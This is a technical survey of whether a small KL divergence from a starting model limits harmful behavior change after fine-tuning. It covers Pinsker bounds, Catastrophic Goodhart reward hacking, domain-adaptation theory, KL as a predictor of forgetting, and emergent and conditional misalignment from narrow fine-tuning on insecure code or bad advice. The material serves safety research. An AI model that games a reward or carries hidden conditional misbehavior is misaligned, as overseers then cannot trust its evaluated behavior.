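A small KL between replies, unlike the PAC-Bayes bounds, limits behavioral change on the prompts where the KL was small. The main step is Pinsker's inequality, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) gives a short proof that suits this case.

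Fix a prompt x. Let a be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives a harmful reply, b the same probability for the starting model, and k(x) the reverse KL between their replies. Sort all possible replies into harmful and harmless. The KL then splits into a part that depends only on a and b, a part for differences among the harmful replies, and a part for differences among the harmless replies. The last two parts cannot be negative, so dropping them leaves

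k(x) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≥ 2(a − b)²

The second inequality holds because the middle expression and its first derivative in a are both zero at a = b, and its second derivative in a is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is at least 4. Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality, |a − b| ≤ √(k(x)/2). This bound also holds for forward KL, and for a judge's label that takes values between 0 and 1.

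The next step averages over prompts. The average of √(k(x)/2) is never more than the square root of the average of k(x)/2, because the square root curves downward (this is Jensen's inequality). For two prompts with KLs of 0 and 0.08 nats, the first is 0.10 and the second is 0.14. So

behavioral change on Q ≤ √( average KL per response on Q / 2 )

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) derives this limit for the rate of harmful responses, then doubles it for tidiness. Its proof averages the KL and the harm rate over the same prompts. *TMS* (2026) likewise averages the KL over the evaluation prompts, and *NeuronGuard* (2026) averages it over unsafe prompts.

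By Pinsker's inequality, an average KL of 0.02 nats per response limits the change in any judged rate to √0.01, or 10 percentage points. But KL adds up over tokens. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shows that, with a fixed cap on KL per token, this limit grows with the square root of the response's length. At 0.01 nats per token, it reaches 100 percentage points by 200 tokens and no longer rules out any change.

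| Reply length (tokens) | KL per response (nats) | Limit on the change in a judged rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 10 points |
| 20 | 0.2 | 32 points |
| 50 | 0.5 | 50 points |
| 200 | 2 | 100 points |

A divergence of 2 nats still limits the change, though not enough to give a developer much reassurance. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality at this range, which limits the change to √(1 − e⁻ᴷᴸ), or 93 percentage points at 2 nats.

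Much of the looseness comes from the two parts the proof drops. For example, a model that learns to refuse more formally may refuse exactly as often as before, yet its KL from the starting model could be several nats, all from the change in wording.

Long reasoning traces make this worse. If only the final answer matters, the relevant KL is between the two models' distributions of final answers. This is never larger than the KL between whole replies, but computing it requires summing over every trace that leads to each answer. The trace may matter too. Latif and colleagues count a reply as unsafe if the visible reasoning gives harmful help, even when the final answer is a refusal.

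### Limits that depend on the starting rate

Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit on how much the rate of misbehavior can rise, whether the starting model misbehaves half the time or almost never. Stopping the proof one step earlier gives a much tighter limit for rare behaviors. With an average reverse KL of 0.02 nats per response, the highest possible rates after fine-tuning are as follows.

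| Rate in the starting model | Pinsker's inequality | One step earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 11% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |

This works for rates averaged over many prompts as well as for a single prompt. Forward KL gives a weaker limit for the rarest behavior, about 2.4% instead of 1.2%, which is another reason to report the direction of the KL.

*Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) extends this idea by considering, for each rate α in the starting model, the highest rate that any behavior starting at α could reach in the new model. This maximum occurs when the replies labeled harmful are those whose probability increased most, taken in order until they make up a share α of the starting model's replies.

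In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N replies and a reward function picks one. If a behavior has rate α before selection, its rate afterward is provably at most 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. A behavior that starts at 1% can therefore reach at most 9.6% when N is 10. The usual bound on the KL divergence for N = 10 is 1.40 nats, and applying Pinsker's inequality to it limits the rate only to 85%.

Kulynych and Asoodeh also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. Without retraining it, they changed how it ran, either by switching to vLLM, a faster serving program, or by storing the weights at lower precision. They estimated upper and lower limits on how often each version would comply with harmful requests, then compared these limits with the rates a judge measured on three benchmarks of 100 to 200 prompts. With vLLM, the limits on one benchmark stayed within 5 percentage points of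 the original model's rate. At lower precision the limits were far apart, but on another benchmark the measured rate nearly reached the lower limit, so such a wide range was not always excessive.

Estimating these limits doesn't require anyone to judge the new model's replies. But the error in the estimates can grow with the largest factor by which any reply's probability increased. For replies of 512 tokens, that factor could be enormous, so the results are better read as estimates than as guarantees. They also apply only to the benchmark prompts on which Kulynych and Asoodeh computed the probabilities.

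### Outcomes with no upper limit

All of these limits apply to outcomes between 0 and 1. For an outcome between 0 and 50, Pinsker's limit is 50 times as large. If the outcome has no upper bound, a small KL may not restrict its average at all.

In reinforcement learning, developers often penalize reverse KL from the starting model because they don't fully trust the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero, but no more true utility than the starting model.

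The construction makes extremely high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the starting model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, so its average reward is 2. The new model is identical except that its reward exceeds some high threshold t with probability 100/t.

| Threshold t | Share of replies above it, new model | Reverse KL (nats) | Average reward, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
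| 1,000 | 10% | 1.06 | 202 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.13 | 202 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 202 |

The KL shrinks because it depends on how often the model does something unusual and on the logarithm of how unusual it is. The average reward also depends on the size of the payoff, which grows in proportion to t.

This does not contradict Pinsker's inequality. In the last row, the model behaves as before on 99.99% of replies, so no judged rate can have changed by more than about 0.01 percentage points. The failure is that training appears to succeed while true utility stays the same. This becomes dangerous if the harm from a single reply is also unbounded, because a few extremely harmful replies could then outweigh everything else.

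If the reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence does limit the average reward. For example, if the reward has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise its average by at most 0.2. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the utility of the best model grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility is light-tailed but unbounded. They say, however, that independence seems not to hold in practice.

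Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly near-normal reward distributions, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence from the starting model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and other sources of reward could behave differently. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward, such as a pass or fail mark, rules the problem out.

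### From training prompts to other prompts

The guarantee so far needs the KL on Q, and a developer usually has the KL on P. The two are related only through how often prompts from Q appear in P. Let M be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) over all prompts, which is the most that any prompt is overrepresented in Q. Then

average KL on Q = Σ P(x) × (Q(x)/P(x)) × k(x) ≤ M × average KL on P

Suppose one training prompt in 10,000 comes from Q and the rest are medical questions. M is then at most 10,000, so an average of 0.0001 nats on the training mix allows 1 nat on the off-domain prompts. The average reaches 1 nat there if the two models are identical on every medical question and differ only on the rare prompts. At 1 nat, Pinsker's inequality allows a change of 71 percentage points. Even the tighter limit allows a behavior that started at 0.1% to reach 22%, which is more than the 19.75% in the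 bad-medical-advice experiment.

Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 points on Q would require an average distance of at most 0.000002 nats on P. A sample of 5,400 prompts from this mix could miss a violation, because it has a 58% chance of including none from Q.

If P contains no prompts from Q, the ratio is infinite and the KL on P puts no limit on the KL on Q. For example, a model with two weights could refuse with probability 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)), where every training prompt has x₂ = 0 and every off-domain prompt has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Changing w₂ from 5 to −5 doesn't change the refusal probability on any training prompt, so the KL on P is zero. On Q, the refusal rate falls from 99.3% to 0.7%, and the KL is 4.93 nats.

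Gradient descent on P would never make this change, since the training loss doesn't depend on w₂. The example rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that real fine-tuning behaves this way. In a language model, the same weights handle both kinds of prompt, so a change that affects P will often affect Q too. KL on P could therefore still be a useful predictor. But some models look normal on most prompts and behave badly on a few, such as the five Qwen models with hidden behaviors that Kane and colleagues tested.

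Papers sometimes switch from one distribution to the other without saying so. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* derives a limit on the harm rate that includes a KL term, then bounds that term by the training loss. This step holds only if the prompts in the limit are the fine-tuning prompts, but the paper's safety tests use separate benchmarks of harmful requests. The training loss also measures KL on the dataset's replies, which are not samples from the fine-tuned model.

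In the same paper, raising the weight on the KL penalty from 0.5 to 2 reduced the safety score on one benchmark from 85.45% to 71.21%. Either the KL on the benchmark's prompts did not fall, or it fell but the limit was too loose to prevent the lower score.

Springer and colleagues observe that people often treat a limit on KL during training as protection against harmful deviation from a safe model. In the paper's theory, however, alignment loss depends on KL measured on the alignment prompts. *ThinkSafe*, which trains a model on its own safe replies, warns that its analysis does not show that behavior preserved on one prompt distribution carries over to another.

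### Domain-adaptation bounds

Domain adaptation studies models that learn on one distribution and are used on another, such as a spam filter applied to a new user's inbox. Its theorems do relate a model's error on P to its error on Q.

The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, so for a language model the answer might be whether it refuses. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it states that

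error on Q ≤ error on P + D + λ

D is a discrepancy between the two distributions. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in a chosen set, between how often the two classifiers disagree on P and how often they disagree on Q. λ is the lowest combined error on P and Q that any single classifier in the set achieves.

One lemma in the proof applies directly to a starting model and its fine-tuned version. Because it concerns how often two classifiers disagree, it doesn't involve correct answers and needs no λ:

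disagreement on Q ≤ disagreement on P + D

The theorem links the two distances only loosely when D is large, and D is large whenever the set of classifiers is rich. If the set includes two models that agree on all of P and disagree on all of Q, like the pair with w₂ = 5 and w₂ = −5, then D is 1 and the limit rules nothing out. Ben-David and colleagues estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell prompts from P and Q apart. A classifier could easily tell medical questions from questions about boredom or quick money, so the estimate there would be close to 1. The theorem is most useful when the two domains are hard to tell apart, which is rarely true of off-domain prompts.

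Computing λ requires correct answers on Q, so users of the theorem who don't have them must assume that λ is small. For emergent misalignment, this assumption may well be true and still not help. The "correct" answers are harmful advice on medical questions and aligned replies elsewhere. λ is small because a model that gave bad advice only about medicine would do well on both, but fine-tuning produced a different model.

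PAC-Bayes versions of the theorem replace the worst case with an average. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers*, draw pairs of classifiers from the posterior and compare how often they disagree on P and on Q. This discrepancy is never larger than D, and anyone with unlabeled samples from both distributions can estimate it. It works less well for a single fine-tuned model, because as the noise around the weights shrinks, every draw from the posterior gives nearly the same model and the disagreement goes to zero on both P and Q. The discrepancy then vanishes even if the model performs badly on Q, and the terms that nobody can estimate have to account for any increase in error from P to Q.

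In *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015) call the assumption that those terms are small a major weakness of the earlier approach. Their replacement multiplies the error on P by a measure of Q/P and adds a term for the part of Q that P never covers. For a single model, the simplest version of the bound becomes

error on Q ≤ M × error on P + worst-case error on the uncovered part of Q

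where M is now the largest ratio on examples that P does cover. This is the density-ratio bound from before with an extra allowance for new prompts. When P and Q have nothing in common, all of Q is uncovered and the allowance can be as large as 1.

### Measuring on P or on Q

Distance on P is easy to measure, because the prompts are already at hand and many training programs compute it anyway, but it guarantees nothing about Q. Measuring distance on Q does give a guarantee, but it requires prompts from Q, and a developer who has those can run the fine-tuned model on them and judge the replies.

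Judging replies directly is often more precise than using KL to bound the change in behavior. With 1,000 independent prompts and one reply to each, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 3.9 points above the measured one. For Pinsker's inequality to limit the change to 3.9 points, the average KL would have to be about 0.003 nats per response, or 0.000015 per token for a 200-token reply. Few fine-tuning runs that teach a model anything are likely to keep the KL that low on prompts where the model's wording can change.

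Distance on Q still has the advantage of covering every judged behavior at once, including ones nobody has thought to look for, although only on the prompts in the sample. It also works as a training penalty. Benjamin and colleagues trained a network on eight versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, kept 1,024 examples from earlier versions, and penalized changes in the network's outputs on those examples. The network retained more of its performance on the first version than one that was simply retrained on the same examples.

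They could do this because they knew which earlier tasks to protect. For a general chat model, the nearest equivalent is a large, varied pool of real user requests, which needs no labels. The density-ratio bound still applies within the pool. On a subject that makes up 1% of the requests, the KL could be 100 times the average, so guaranteeing a change of at most 10 points on that subject would require an average KL of 0.0002 nats per response.

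## KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

KL on the training prompts could predict what happens on other prompts, though it guarantees nothing about them. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of example replies, while reinforcement learning samples replies from the model as it trains and rewards the better ones. Researchers call training on-policy when it uses the model's own current replies and offline when it uses replies collected beforehand.

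Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task. Their explanation, which they call RL's Razor, is that reinforcement learning tends to find the solutions closest in KL to the starting model.

### Three language tasks, a robot and a toy

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was fine-tuned separately on math questions, chemistry questions and software tool use, with either supervised learning or reinforcement learning. For math and chemistry, the supervised training data were correct answers from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. Forgetting was measured as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming).

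Both methods can gain skill on a new task at the expense of old skills, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was math. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm, showed the same contrast when it learned to pick up a can and was tested on opening and closing drawers. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, still showed the trade-off when trained on chemistry with supervised fine-tuning.

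To look for the cause, they built a toy version they could run hundreds of times. They trained a small image network on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. For the digits, the network had to name any digit of the right parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing images.

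Many output distributions solve this task perfectly, and some are much further from the starting network than others. One set of supervised labels used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digits, the reinforcement learning runs and the supervised runs with either set of labels fell on one curve, and a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96.

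In the language models, the R² was 0.71. The paper attributes the remaining scatter to measurement noise, noting that the fit's errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't rule out real differences between runs.

### Rival measures and sparse updates

Shenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to other measures of change in the toy network.

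| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |
| Activation change, Euclidean | 0.55 |

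Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation, but total variation predicted forgetting less well than KL did.

The Fisher-weighted result is surprising because the Fisher matrix was computed on the clothing task, which the network was forgetting. For small weight changes, half the squared Fisher-weighted distance approximates the KL divergence on that task, which should track forgetting closely. The low score suggests that the weights had moved too far for the approximation to hold.

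Shenfeld and colleagues give these scores only for the toy experiment. They say that no alternative predictor was consistently reliable in their other experiments, but they don't rank the predictors for language models, and forward KL's narrow lead over reverse KL may not hold there.

Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea and traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse.

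A sparse update doesn't ensure low forgetting either. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares four methods on Llama models of three sizes. One method learns which weights to delete, and it deleted under 0.05% of them. Its forward KL stayed at or below 0.05, and its accuracy on earlier tasks stayed within one point of the starting model's. LoRA and MTH, a method that trains 0.05% of the weights, reached a KL of 0.4 to 1.3 and lost up to 5.4 points. Full fine-tuning reached a KL of 1.0 to 1.5 but lost only 1.3 to 3.1 points. The method with the lowest KL forgot the least, but the largest loss did not come with the largest KL.

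### The nearest solution

Let p be the starting model's distribution over replies to a prompt and p(S) the probability that its reply is correct. For any distribution q that gives only correct replies,

KL(q, p) = KL(q, p restricted to S) − ln p(S)

The second term is the same for every q, so the nearest perfect distribution is the one that makes the first term zero. That distribution keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among correct replies, and you can produce it by sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong replies. Its reverse KL from the starting model is −ln p(S).

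For example, suppose that when shown a 4, the starting network gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. The nearest distribution with perfect accuracy gives each even digit 0.20, at a reverse KL of 0.22 nats. Always answering 0 is also perfectly accurate, but its reverse KL is 1.83 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues used labels drawn from this nearest distribution for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. These experiments are better evidence than the curve, because the experimenters changed the KL deliberately while keeping the task and the training method fixed. (The formula they print for the nearest labels minimizes forward KL, which is infinite for any perfect labeling if the starting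 network ever errs. Ignoring the infinite terms gives the same labels as reverse KL.)

Their theorem is that repeated reinforcement learning updates lead to the perfect model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model, even though training is never given that model as a target. The theorem treats each update as two steps. The first keeps only the correct samples, which gives the perfect distribution nearest to the current model. The second moves the model as close to that distribution as its architecture allows.

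The proof assumes a finite set of possible replies, a reward of 0 or 1, and nearly exact completion of every second step, whereas practical reinforcement learning takes one small gradient step at a time. It also assumes that the possible models form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. Neural networks generally do not form such a family, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the conditions also conflict if read literally, because every model in the family must give every reply a nonzero probability, but one of them must never give a wrong reply. The theorem can therefore describe at most a limit that training approaches.

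Even the solution closest to the starting model can be far from it. The minimum reverse KL is 0.69 nats if the starting model succeeds half the time, but 4.6 nats if it succeeds 1% of the time. The theorem also covers only replies to the new task's prompts, so the evidence linking KL to forgetting comes from the experiments.

### On-policy and offline training

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning is on-policy and uses wrong answers. To separate the effects of these differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods. GRPO is on-policy and lowers the probability of wrong answers, while 1–0 Reinforce, a simpler on-policy method, learns only from correct ones. Both led to a lower KL and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, an offline method that also uses wrong answers.

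In *Retaining by Doing*, Howard Chen, Noam Razin and colleagues also concluded that on-policy data is the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. Supervised fine-tuning on Countdown raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised its Countdown score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

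One of their results does not fit easily with the idea of a nearest solution. They sampled five replies per prompt from the starting model and used the correct ones for supervised fine-tuning. By the formula above, these replies come from the nearest perfect distribution. Yet when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained this way on general knowledge, its KL was 39.3 and it lost 34.6 points on other tasks. With GRPO, the KL was 4.1 and the loss was 0.3 points. Training repeatedly on a small sample can evidently take a model far from the distribution that produced the sample. Generating new replies from the current model at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially.

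On-policy data does not always prevent forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which the model writes a reply and a copy of the model, given extra information such as the solution, supplies a target for every token. They trained on math, science, tool use and coding in turn. Accuracy on tool use fell from 48.90% in the starting model to 9.93%, and a version that continually updated the copy collapsed to near zero. GRPO ended above the starting model in every category.

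Models can also forget badly under GRPO-style training. *CFA* (2026) tests models that handle both images and text. After reinforcement learning on medical questions or puzzles without regularization, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on its worst-hit benchmark fell by 25% to 39%. When trained on navigation instead, the same model lost at most 2.2% by this measure, but an otherwise similar 2-billion-parameter model lost 40.5%. Averages over many benchmarks can hide losses like these.

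Supervised fine-tuning can cause much less forgetting than these comparisons suggest. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) attributes much of the damage to large learning rates. For example, in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 invented news stories. At the learning rate that taught the most new facts, the model lost 25.4 points on math. At a gentler setting it lost 4.6 points, and its accuracy on questions about the news was still 36.3%, compared with 40.9% at the first setting. However, Chen and colleagues found that a low learning rate usually kept supervised fine-tuning from matching reinforcement learning on the new task.

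A method's KL can also vary with the training setup. Earlier work found that evolution strategies produced a much lower KL than GRPO on a single task, but Hoy and colleagues found that this advantage did not hold generally when they trained on several tasks in turn.

### Tests of the KL relationship by other groups

Chen and colleagues' figures for 18 runs of two small models reproduce their overall correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and lost performance, but calculating the correlation separately for each training task gives different results.

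| Training task | KL, GRPO | KL, supervised | Correlation, all six runs | Correlation, four supervised runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.5–2.6 | 25–61 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | 0.4–4.1 | 3–48 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Countdown | 35–71 | 797–1,255 | 0.90 | −0.18 |

Within each task, runs with a higher KL mostly forgot more. The overall correlation is weak in large part because it combines tasks with very different KLs. One model reached a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost no performance outside the training task. After supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge, the same model reached a KL of only 48.4 but lost 28.9 points. A KL threshold chosen on one of these tasks would therefore fail on the other.

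Six runs is a very small sample, and the Countdown correlation comes entirely from the gap between GRPO and the supervised runs. KL was also poor at ranking the two supervised methods, one of which used replies from the starting model and the other replies from a larger model. When these two methods were compared on the same model and task, the one with the higher KL forgot less in four of six cases.

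Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the relationship on two models and two sets of documents, with six training methods for each combination. They correlated KL per token on the training data with the loss on instruction following and on math.

| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
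| Qwen2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

With six runs, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.81 to be statistically significant, so none of these is clearly different from zero. But the negative ones are hard to reconcile with a relationship as strong as the one in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, where the R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84. If the true correlation were 0.84, six runs would give −0.40 or lower well under 1% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that the biomedical documents caused less forgetting, which left less variation for KL to predict.

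How well KL predicts forgetting also depends on whether it is measured per token or per reply. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on different data. The rank correlation between KL and the change in accuracy on earlier tasks was −0.19 for KL per token and −0.48 for KL per reply. Both are negative, as expected if accuracy falls more when KL is higher, but neither is strong.

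*CRAFT* (2026) found the reverse relationship across 11 tasks, with higher-KL tasks causing less forgetting (rank correlation −0.65). The method merges each new task's update into a shared one and gives less weight to updates that have drifted further, so forgetting rose with the merge weight. KL was measured before merging and forgetting afterwards, so this isn't a real counterexample. To predict forgetting, a developer has to measure KL on the model that users will get.

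Some later papers use the relationship as a premise. Wang and colleagues prove that the token-by-token targets in their self-distillation method are at least as far in KL from the starting model as the nearest distribution with the same success rate. They assume that more KL means more forgetting, and conclude that the method should forget more. Their experiments agree with that conclusion, but Wang and colleagues explain the forgetting with measurements of drift in weights and reply embeddings, so the experiments do not independently test KL as a predictor. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights* also takes the relationship as established.

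### Why one curve may not fit every task

Suppose fine-tuning on one dataset lowers performance on earlier tasks by 10 points per nat of KL, and fine-tuning on another lowers it by 5. A researcher saves five checkpoints from each run, at KLs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Within each run, KL predicts forgetting perfectly. A straight line fitted to all ten checkpoints has an R² of 0.62, mainly because KL and forgetting both grow as training continues. But one final model has forgotten twice as much as the other at the same KL.

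In the toy experiment, each method had 15 learning rates, two schedules and two training lengths, for 60 complete runs. Shenfeld and colleagues counted about 500 per method because they included checkpoints from the middle of training, so most points on the curve are earlier or later stages of the same runs. Training time can't fully explain the curve, because different methods and labels also fell on it. But every point came from the same two tasks, digits and clothing, so the experiment can't show whether another pair would produce a different curve.

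Theory gives a reason to expect different curves. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model's predictions on an old task are already correct, the increase in its cross-entropy loss on that task after new training equals the forward KL on the old task's data. KL on the new task can therefore predict this increase only as well as it tracks KL on the old one. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly says that penalizing KL on the new task can prevent forgetting only if the old and new data are similar enough.

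How closely training KL and off-domain KL track each other depends on how much the tasks share. In the earlier two-weight model, fitting either dataset changed the output on that dataset by 1, but it changed the off-domain output by 10 for the first dataset and 0.1 for the second. If the outputs are the means of normal distributions with equal variance, KL is proportional to the square of the change, so the off-domain KL is 100 times the training KL for the first dataset and a hundredth of it for the second. Within each dataset, training KL predicts off-domain KL exactly, but the same training KL corresponds to 10,000 times as much off-domain KL for the first dataset as for the second.

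A single KL value also can't describe a run that improves some abilities and damages others. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, math training raised one model's scores by 10.4 points on a math benchmark and 1.5 on tool use but lowered its score on logic puzzles by 7.1. Across their runs, the largest losses tended to be on tasks at an intermediate distance from the training data, while performance on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a change in a model's predictions need not be forgetting, since new evidence can justify the change.

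*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyzes forgetting without relying on the KL relationship. It represents a model as a mixture of an old behavior, with weight β, and a new one, with weight 1 − β. If the two never produce the same output and the new behavior is already correct, the supervised loss on new data is ln(1/(1 − β)) plus a constant. The logarithmic term falls from 1.39 at β = 0.75 to zero at β = 0, so training removes the old behavior completely even though the model represents it perfectly.

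They also prove that minimizing reverse KL to a target that includes the old behavior preserves that behavior. When the old and new behaviors are normal distributions δ standard deviations apart, the pull on the old one is at most proportional to e^(−δ²/8) times the distance between them. The exponential factor is 0.61 at δ = 2 and 0.011 at δ = 6.

The comparison is uneven because the supervised objective contains only new data, while the reverse-KL target contains both behaviors. If a tenth of the supervised data were old, the best supervised model would keep the old behavior with a weight of exactly one tenth. The reverse-KL target also corresponds to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which Shenfeld and colleagues used in only one version of the toy experiment. Finally, the theoretical model has no prompts. It describes one kind of reply replacing another in a single distribution,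 so it doesn't explain why training on one kind of prompt changes the replies to another.

### Capabilities and safety

Almost all of this evidence concerns capabilities. Among Shenfeld and colleagues' six benchmarks, the closest to safety is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets but averaged them with the other tasks when comparing forgetting with KL. Domingues and colleagues found that two models can lose different amounts of capability and still become equally misaligned.

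Padmanabhan and colleagues' results give some reason to think safety behavior could be fragile. The skills that declined most were those the model had gained in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In three of four models, the correlation between a skill's gain in post-training and its later loss was 0.83 to 0.98, and in the fourth it was 0.56. Models learn much of their refusal behavior in post-training, but Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test refusals.

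The theorem about nearest solutions does not rule out harmful behavior if the reward is harmful. In the bad-medical-advice experiment, the starting model gave misaligned answers to 0.23% of new medical questions. If a reward favored exactly those answers, and the starting model gave them equally often on every question, the nearest perfect solution would give bad advice every time. Its reverse KL would be −ln 0.0023, or about 6.1 nats. A harmless task that the starting model could do 0.23% of the time would have the same minimum KL.

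## Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues made models broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on Python coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They trained one set of control models on the same requests paired with secure code. For another set, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Neither control dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the effect depends on the requests as well as the replies. The second control dataset may also move a model less far from its starting point, because an aligned model is more willing to write insecure code when the user has a good reason to want it.

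In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later tested GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching dataset. These models still behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials.

Fine-tuning on insecure code has only a weak effect on small open models. Kaczér and colleagues compared the misalignment rates it produced with those from subtly harmful advice on three subjects, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

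| Training data | 7B, unrelated questions | 7B, same domain | 32B, unrelated questions | 32B, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 51.6% | 4.2% | 56.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 51.7% | 35.4% | 64.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 22.7% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 16.8% | 40.8% | 25.3% |

The code and medical models had nearly the same misalignment rate inside their own domains, but the medical models were misaligned far more often than the code models outside them. Models trained on legal or security data were misaligned more often on unrelated questions than on questions about their training subject, partly because many of their in-domain replies were incoherent and the judge doesn't count incoherent replies as misaligned.

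### Misalignment from a rank-one update

Edward Turner and colleagues made cleaner datasets for studying the effect, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They used GPT-4o to write harmless questions on each topic, with a subtly wrong answer and a correct answer to each question. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned and stayed coherent.

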